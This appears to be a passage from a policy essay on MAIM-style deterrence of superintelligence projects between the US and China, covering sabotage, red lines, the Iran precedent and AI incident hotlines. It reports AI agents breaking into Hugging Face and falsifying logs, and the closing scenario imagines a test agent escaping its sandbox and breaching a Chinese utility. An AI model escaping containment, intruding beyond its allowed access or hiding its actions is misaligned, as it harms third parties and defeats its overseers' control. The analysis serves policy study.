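The paper finds no such restraint in a race to build an AI that matches people at every task, because the winner's dominance would leave the loser unable to strike back. Under MAIM, rivals therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress this difference in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They describe MAIM as preemption, which works even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project.

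Hendrycks and Khoja were responding partly to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, in which Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. These include an unmistakable trigger, missiles that radar can detect on approach, a known attacker, and weapons that survive to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney think AI lacks some of the seven and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer on two of them, since a preventive attack doesn't need a known attacker or surviving weapons. But it needs a clear trigger, good visibility and a high chance of success at least as much as retaliation does.

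Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, raises a more basic objection to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

MAIM also differs from enforcing a treaty. Under the reference agreement, both governments accept the threshold beforehand, a secretariat examines the evidence, and the accused can explain itself. A country that relies on MAIM chooses the forbidden line itself, judges its own evidence and acts alone, perhaps against a project that its rival has openly declared. (Its more violent options would probably be illegal, for the reasons given earlier.)

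Hendrycks and Khoja deny that threatening sabotage is coercion. They see sabotage as self-defence against a rival's coercive bid for total dominance. This argument holds only if the attacker knows what the project is for. A company that automates its research to sell better software could look much the same to Beijing as a government seeking dominance.

### How dangerous is a rival's lead?

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that neutralize a rival's nuclear forces, for instance by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers. If the superintelligence's owners lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a rival to feel threatened whether a project to build a superintelligence succeeds or fails.

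Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get so far ahead. When they wrote, they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, and they think it could probably steal a leading American model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant discovery would need years of testing and manufacturing before it changed the military balance.

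Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a few months' lead into a huge one. If research ran at ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a rival's model is arguably a mild form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap. The disagreement is therefore about whether automated research would be that much faster, and whether armed forces could use the results before a rival caught up.

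Leaders also have to believe in the danger before they will risk a war over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

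Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. That is a good reason to expect plans for sabotage to exist, but a president needs to be far more convinced to approve an attack than officials do to plan it.

### Seeing the project in time

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives several reasons why a secret recursion would be hard to recognise from outside. Spies can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms, which leave few visible signs, may matter just as much. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington with a strong model it had developed cheaply. A breakthrough might also come faster than agencies can report it, and at least a dozen American laboratories would need watching.

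Spying on a rival's AI project can make matters worse. A spy who can follow the project's progress can usually copy the work too, so the rival has good reason to tighten its secrecy and spread false information about how far it has got.

Arnold worries that American officials might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for an ordinary cloud service for a superintelligence project and sabotage it, or might miss a real project until it had succeeded. Under the earlier rule for acting on uncertain evidence, a government that thinks overlooking a superintelligence would be nine times as bad as a mistaken attack should attack when the probability that the project is real is just over 10 per cent. Nearly nine in ten projects attacked at that probability would be harmless.

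Each government would also know that its rival reasons this way, which would give it a motive to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other even if nobody had written about it, and would do so with less warning and more confusion. This is a reasonable defence of trying to regulate the threat, but it doesn't make a rival's project any easier to see.

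The red line, the point at which the threat takes effect, is a further problem. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern this line. A country must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, rivals must be able to monitor it, and both sides must be able to communicate clearly where it is. The other four are that the threatening country is able to act, that it is willing to act, that the threatened harm outweighs the gain, and that the target responds to incentives at all.

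He doubts that a recursion can serve as the line. AI systems take over research gradually, so a laboratory can always claim that today's step was no different from yesterday's. Its own staff can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after training. Full automation is also about as late as the line could be drawn.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also deny that a deterrent needs a precise line. American generals have suggested they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has yet shut down the American power grid. But any government that attacks a power grid knows it is committing a hostile act, while a laboratory that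 lets its AI write a little more of the code each month may not realize it is approaching a line.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Much of the monitoring could then rely on satellites and chip records. As he says, this would delay some of AI's benefits, because a rule about large clusters would also restrict projects that threaten nobody.

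### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Hendrycks and colleagues think a frontier AI project is almost impossible to protect. It needs enormous data centers, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also interfere during construction, recruit insiders or threaten something else the country values.

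The critics mostly accept that sabotage would damage a rival's AI project but doubt that it would stop it. Abecassis notes that developers save their progress and can go back to an earlier copy. An attack on equipment would probably reach only part of it, because many companies operate the chips. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them down. Mazarr adds that there would be hundreds of targets, and that neither country could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

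Sabotage may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if projects became very resistant to covert interference, governments would be left with only missile threats, which it calls dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether countries could keep sabotaging each other, since each attack may use up a method and show the target how to defend against it.

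A country that is slightly behind can still gain a lot by delaying the leader. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap while the leader stands still, so sabotage that stopped the leader for a year would let the follower catch up. Whichever country then pulled ahead would become the obvious target.

If both sides sabotage each other equally, the leader's advantage can grow. Suppose the leader would finish in 24 months and the follower in 30. If sabotage halves the speed of both projects, they finish in 48 and 60 months, and the lead grows from six months to a year. The two countries have gained two years to negotiate, but the follower has more to fear than before if the talks fail.

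Hendrycks and Khoja are mainly hoping for that extra time. They say MAIM only needs to hold off superintelligence for some years, until governments can set up something more stable. They also think an ambitious rival would spend heavily on protecting itself, which would leave less for research.

### What attacks on Iran's nuclear programme achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts included covert sabotage and, later, open bombing.

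The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, though neither has officially said so. According to the MIRI essay, the worm probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Obama administration officials estimated that it set Iran back 18 months to two years, *The New York Times* reported in 2012, but other experts thought the delay was much shorter. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the damage.

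In 2012 hackers erased data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and others overwhelmed the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both, but nobody has shown that either was a direct response to Stuxnet. IAEA inspectors continued to visit Natanz and could count the centrifuges that Iran removed.

The bombing of June 2025 did far more damage. Israel began it on 13 June, and nine days later the United States struck three nuclear sites, including the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. American military intelligence estimated the delay at a few months in a leaked early assessment, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, then a smaller number at an American air base in Qatar after giving advance notice. The fighting ended after 12 days.

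Until the bombing, IAEA inspectors had regular access to Iran's declared enrichment plants. Once Iran suspended cooperation, the agency lost track of the highly enriched uranium. The attackers had gained time but lost much of their ability to tell how Iran was using it. An AI project could take even more advantage of a period of reduced monitoring, because a copy of its weights would be far easier to hide than several hundred kilograms of uranium.

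Iran is therefore mixed evidence for MAIM. The attacks show that governments will sometimes act preventively. But Iran had faced the threat of attack for about two decades and responded by building a plant under a mountain. The threat may have helped dissuade it from taking the last steps to a bomb, though its leaders could have had other reasons to stop short.

China would be a much more dangerous target than Iran, which had no nuclear weapons and chose a limited response against the United States. An American president could not count on similar restraint from a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads, and Chinese leaders would have even more reason to hesitate before attacking Texas.

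### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney regard this as MAIM's biggest weakness. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk the United States achieving dominance than risk starting a nuclear war.

A rough calculation shows what they would have to weigh. Let r be the chance that the American project would otherwise bring domination or disaster, s the chance that an attack prevents this, and e the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If the leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, attacking makes sense only when

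r × s > e.

If r is 20 per cent and s is 50 per cent, they should attack only if the chance of nuclear war is below 10 per cent. If they expect sabotage to cause only a delay, s might be 20 per cent, which lowers the limit to 4 per cent. A covert attack is less likely than a missile strike to start a war, so the mildest threats are the easiest to believe, but they are also the least likely to stop the project.

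Katzke and Futerman think leaders might attack anyway. A limited non-nuclear attack could be more tempting because it would seem unlikely to provoke full retaliation, but leaders might misjudge the response.

Even a believable threat may fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage costs a country only the money it spent, its loss might be a tenth of what it would gain if the project succeeded. Under the earlier condition for deterring a cheat, sabotage would then need at least a 91 per cent chance of success.

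Abecassis uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that it will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the retaliation would outweigh the gains. Denial is usually more stable, but he doubts that sabotage can make failure likely enough. If it can't, a government would have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which could easily start a wider war.

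Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Tying the worst consequences to recursion would push the rival towards safer methods. A rival that fortified its project and refused all inspection would also reveal its intentions, and others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". They don't say what those steps are, which a government facing such a rival would need to know.

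The threat also has to be widely known. Most people still regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese views find no fear of imminent strategic defeat. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents urge the United States to make clear its position on rivals' destabilising projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes obvious, and note that people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd.

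### From threats to inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues say that rivals would have to maintain MAIM deliberately, as the superpowers did with nuclear deterrence. The table lists their main suggestions, with an objection to each.

| Measure | Intended effect | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on an escalation ladder, from spying through covert and open sabotage to military strikes | The target can recognise a limited attack as a warning | The target may rank the same attack much higher on the ladder |
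| Build large data centers far from cities | An attack would kill fewer people | Leaders may find it easier to order one |
| Agree not to bury or fortify data centers | Both projects stay vulnerable, so neither side fears a protected one | They also stay vulnerable to other countries and to terrorists |
| Admit inspectors, possibly AI systems that report only on compliance | Rivals can leave ordinary AI services alone | Inspectors may learn where an attack would do most damage |
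| Build joint off-switches | The two governments can stop a project without violence | Each may fear that the other will misuse the switch |

Barnett and Scher say stability depends on how well rivals can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout takes. Governments can influence all three. For instance, if the parties dismantled nine tenths of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 29 days instead of three, giving a rival nearly four more weeks to notice and respond. They compare such dismantling with the Washington naval treaty of 1922, under which countries scrapped existing ships.

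Chips may matter less once AI systems can do the research themselves. A country might then break out quickly even with few chips, and the parties might have to delete their most capable systems. Barnett and Scher admit that it would be very hard to verify that no copies remained.

With good monitoring and longer breakout times, MAIM would start to resemble an ordinary arms control agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for this, because a country that fears sabotage has a reason to open its data centers and show that it is doing nothing threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would hurry to accept inspection without such pressure.

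Abecassis finds the reasoning circular. A government can't credibly threaten to punish a recursion it can't see, so it can't use that threat to get the access it needs to see one. It would have to threaten something else, and he warns that any access gained that way would need close scrutiny before anyone trusted it.

The threat could also make countries less willing to accept inspection. Coe and Vaynman found that states resist openness when it helps an attacker, and under MAIM the inspecting country is openly planning an attack. Barnett and Scher describe a similar tension over security, which would have to be strong enough to keep criminals out but weak enough to let a rival look in and interfere.

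India and Pakistan solved a smaller version of this problem by promising not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They made the agreement in 1988 and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. An AI agreement could likewise protect declared data centers as long as they followed the rules, and leave only undeclared ones open to sabotage. That would reward rivals for declaring their sites, but the promise would be hardest to keep in an emergency, when a declared site seemed to be breaking the rules.

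Mazarr would drop the threat. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in research, and protects its society and its data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to trample them.

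These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether data centers should be protected. If Mazarr is right that AI will advance gradually, protection removes the temptation to strike first, with little loss of security. But if one side can suddenly pull far ahead, a well-protected data center is what its rival has most reason to fear, and the rival would be tempted to attack before the protections were finished.

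Katzke and Futerman suggest that strong enforcement may be unnecessary. They see only three ways to race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realise what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Katzke and Futerman write that once leaders on both sides understood this, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

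This removes the need for a detailed doctrine of sabotage, but the restraint still comes partly from fear of attack. The government that an agreement most needs to restrain is one that believes its lead is safe and its AI is under control, and such a government would feel little of this fear.

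## Keeping a dispute from escalating

Fear of attack may restrain some governments, but it can push others into acting too soon. Escalation is an increase in the severity or scope of a dispute that at least one side regards as crossing an important line. The other side may not know the line exists. A dispute over an AI agreement could escalate because one side deliberately applies pressure, misreads the other, or fears acting too late, and a measure that addresses one of these causes may not address the others.

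A government applies deliberate pressure when it worsens a dispute, expecting its rival to give way. In November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American export restrictions if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Misreading happens when a government responds to something its rival did not do, or did not mean to do. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a large language model to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. It's uncertain whether China would have fought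 over one ship, but Beijing could hardly have guessed that a faulty report had led to an attack on the ship.

A government may also escalate because it thinks that waiting will cost it its only chance. On 31 July 1914 Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising its army, because German war plans depended on defeating France before Russia was ready. Thomas Schelling analysed the general problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose that acting first costs a government f, that letting its rival act first costs it s, and that nothing happens if both wait. If the government thinks its rival will act with probability q, waiting is better when

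q < f / s.

If f is 4 and s is 10, the government should wait as long as it puts the chance of an attack below 40 per cent. Better backups and defences might reduce s to 5, which raises the limit to 80 per cent. The danger is that each side's q depends on its guess about the other's. If Beijing thinks Washington is close to its limit, Beijing has more reason to expect an attack, so its own q rises too.

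Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* warns that retaliating with AI-enabled military platforms creates more chances for a platform to fail and provoke the other side again.

| Measure | Route it mainly addresses | What it assumes about the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Misreading | The sender knows what its system did, and the receiver might believe it |
| A standing consultation body | Misreading | Both want the agreement to survive |
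| Advance notice of risky activity | Misreading | The sender plans the activity, and the notice reaches the people on watch |
| Limits on targets | Fear of being too late | Each government controls its own forces and AI agents |
| Time to answer before action | Misreading, fear of being too late | Neither will use the delay to finish what it is hiding |
| Agreed ways to undo penalties | Deliberate pressure | The punisher wants compliance more than it wants a weaker rival |

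### What the 1963 hotline did

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by telegram. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on his way to the telegraph office (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). In 1963, the U.S. and Soviet governments set up a direct teletype link.

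Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. American aircraft took off from a carrier to help, and Washington told Moscow where they were going and why. Without that message, the Soviet Union might have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Two days later Premier Alexei Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop advancing in Syria, and President Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

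The hotline therefore helped with a possible misreading, then carried a deliberate threat within the same week. It also could not ensure that leaders were honest. When President Carter used it to protest the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, and Carter did not believe him. Ruhl cautions that it is hard to judge how well hotlines work, because most crisis messages are classified and we can't know how the same crises would have gone without them.

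In addition to the link, a 1971 agreement required each side to tell the other at once about any nuclear accident that could be misunderstood, and to warn of certain missile launches. Ruhl suggests a similar agreement for AI that would require advance notice of large training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Notice of large tests of hacking agents would also be useful, since such tests have already gone wrong.

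Advance notice can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the message never reached the Russian radar operators. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was opened so he could consider a response. Under an AI agreement, notice would have to reach the people who guard a country's networks, not just its foreign ministry.

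### Rules at sea and a commission in Geneva

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer and Soviet ships collided on two consecutive days. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, captains had to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks on the other navy's ships. The agreement also required several days' notice of dangerous exercises, and naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints.

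Incidents became much less common. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, about 150 American and Soviet naval vessels crowded into the Mediterranean without a serious collision, though some crews still broke the rules by aiming weapons at each other. The agreement worked less well against deliberate pressure. In 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail there.

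An American commission on AI and national security has proposed a version of the 1972 naval agreement for autonomous systems, and Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has also cited the agreement as a model. But the naval rules worked because captains could obey them, and an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions may not follow such rules.

Limits on targets have the same difficulty. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals from two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Such limits should make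 a government less afraid of losing its defences without warning. But if an AI agent enters a protected system by accident, the limits will make the victim less likely to believe it was an accident.

The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, which dealt with suspicions privately. In 1973 American satellites found new Soviet silos that might have been for extra missiles. Soviet delegates said they were launch control centres, and by 1977 American officials agreed. Soviet delegates also complained about large covers over American silos, and the United States reduced their size by about half. Both governments wanted the treaties to last, and neither needed to win an argument in public.

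By the 1980s that had changed, and the commission could not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. It was also slow even when it succeeded. It normally met twice a year, whereas an AI commission would need staff who talk every week.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled on the maritime talks that the American and Chinese militaries have held since 1998. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. The review matters because an emergency message usually goes out before anyone has all the facts.

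### Deadlines and ways back

A deadline can calm a dispute if it gives the accused time to answer and everyone knows that nobody will act before then. The ladder of penalties described earlier allows two days for a first explanation. But the defence telephone link between Washington and Beijing requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Defence officials from the two countries might therefore first speak just as the deadline ran out.

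Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days or more. The parties could set one deadline for confirming receipt, which a duty officer can do within an hour, and a later one for explaining what happened, so that an accuser is less likely to mistake bureaucratic delay for defiance.

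Some exchanges happen too fast for any human deadline. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might treat the response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A rule that automatic defences may block an intrusion but not strike back at its source would help more than a hotline.

Governments also need a way to back down. The Straits Times reported that China suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November 2026. The ban returns unless somebody acts, so two governments distracted by another quarrel could escalate by doing nothing. A penalty that lapses unless somebody renews it is safer. It puts less pressure on the rival, which a government will accept only if it mainly wants the violation to stop. A government that wants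 to keep its rival short of chips anyway will find a reason to renew the penalty.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

After the September summit in Washington, the White House said that the United States and China had agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two commitments but used the term "AI". According to CBS News, China's foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

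The two accounts agree closely, but neither defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. When reporters asked Trump in November what minimal safeguards on AI would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

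Experts who spoke to VOA had fairly similar expectations. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as from an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Karson and Koh would leave out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, because these don't need an emergency response.

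A government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. Triolo says both countries would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even with a strict law, warnings would not be instant. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have waited a week for the American explanation.

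Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway because mature reporting systems could take too long to develop. They suggest that the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry might run it, each supported by a technical agency. Having both diplomats and technical experts on each side matters because talks in Geneva in 2024 stalled when one side's political officials faced the other's technical experts, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

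VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in mid-November the notification mechanism was not yet operational and the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that the Shenzhen talks would work out ways for the governments to warn each other. The Chinese account of the talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent afterwards described an understanding on human control of military decisions, but it did not create a warning channel either.

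### Calls that nobody answers

China has often left American calls unanswered. Karson and Koh list unanswered calls on the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence link went unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. A veteran American diplomat writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier AI talks failed too, either turning into airings of grievances or breaking down over unrelated issues.

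A government could also misuse a working channel. It might stall by saying for two weeks that an incident is "under investigation" while a forbidden training run finishes, or demand concessions in return for answering calls.

Ruhl replies that a history of ignored calls is a reason to build the habit of using the line. In one encouraging example from 2020, American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the defence link to promise his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. Karson and Koh would keep the AI channel in routine use and under civilian control, because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. They also think that neither side will cut off the channel to gain leverage if both fear the same accidents, and they see signs that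 this is starting to happen.

This reply is persuasive for accidents that embarrass or endanger both countries, but weaker for a crisis in which one country stays silent to put pressure on the other. A cheap channel is still worth having if it works only some of the time, provided that nobody treats an unanswered call as evidence of guilt. China didn't answer in 1999 even though it was the country that had been bombed. The agreement should also say that using the channel never delays an inspection deadline, which would remove most of the benefit of stalling.

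### An intruder during a dispute

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. Suppose the reference agreement is in force, and American analysts suspect an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents in western China. They think a run of 10²⁵ FLOP may have begun there 18 days ago, which would leave 11 days until it finishes. On Monday an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes its test environment, breaks into the Chinese utility that supplies the suspected site, and copies the utility's electricity records.

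Without a channel, Chinese engineers find the intruder that evening and trace it to rented American servers. The foreign ministry calls the American embassy. The company hasn't noticed that its agent is missing, so nobody in Washington has heard of it, and officials deny any American involvement. By Wednesday China can show that the servers belong to an American company, and the denial looks like a lie. Beijing suspends inspections and knocks the servers offline to put pressure on Washington. Washington thinks Beijing suspended inspections to protect the secret run, which now has nine days left, and some officials want to disable the cluster while they still can.

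With a channel and a strict reporting law, the company notices on Tuesday and tells the American government within hours. A technical office tells its Chinese counterpart that the agent was not acting on government orders and that the company has shut it down. The message includes the addresses the agent used and the passwords it stole, so Chinese engineers can check these details and lock the intruder out. The inspection of the suspected cluster continues on its original timetable. This matters because the first three steps of the ladder take ten days, and a two-day break would let the run finish before inspectors could order a pause.

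The assurance alone would do little to change Beijing's mind. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Washington would call it an accident 95 per cent of the time if it was one, and perhaps 80 per cent of the time if it was not, so the claim lowers the probability only to about 46 per cent. Disclosing the addresses and passwords is better evidence, because a government running a real operation would rarely give them away. If it would do so 10 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent after an accident, the probability falls from 50 to 11 per cent.

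The channel can't remove the remaining doubt about intentions. An American agency might have released the agent on purpose and sacrificed it once the records were copied. Karson and Koh exclude attribution from their proposed channel to keep it to technical facts, but in this case Beijing most wants to know who was responsible. Even honest American officials may not know everything the agent did. VOA noted that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

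Another problem is that the copied records may show whether the suspected site draws ten megawatts day and night, which American analysts have been trying to find out. Washington can promise to delete the records unread, but Beijing has no way to confirm that it did. If American officials later cite the site's power use as evidence of a violation, Beijing may conclude that the accident was a spying operation, even if the officials are right about the cluster.
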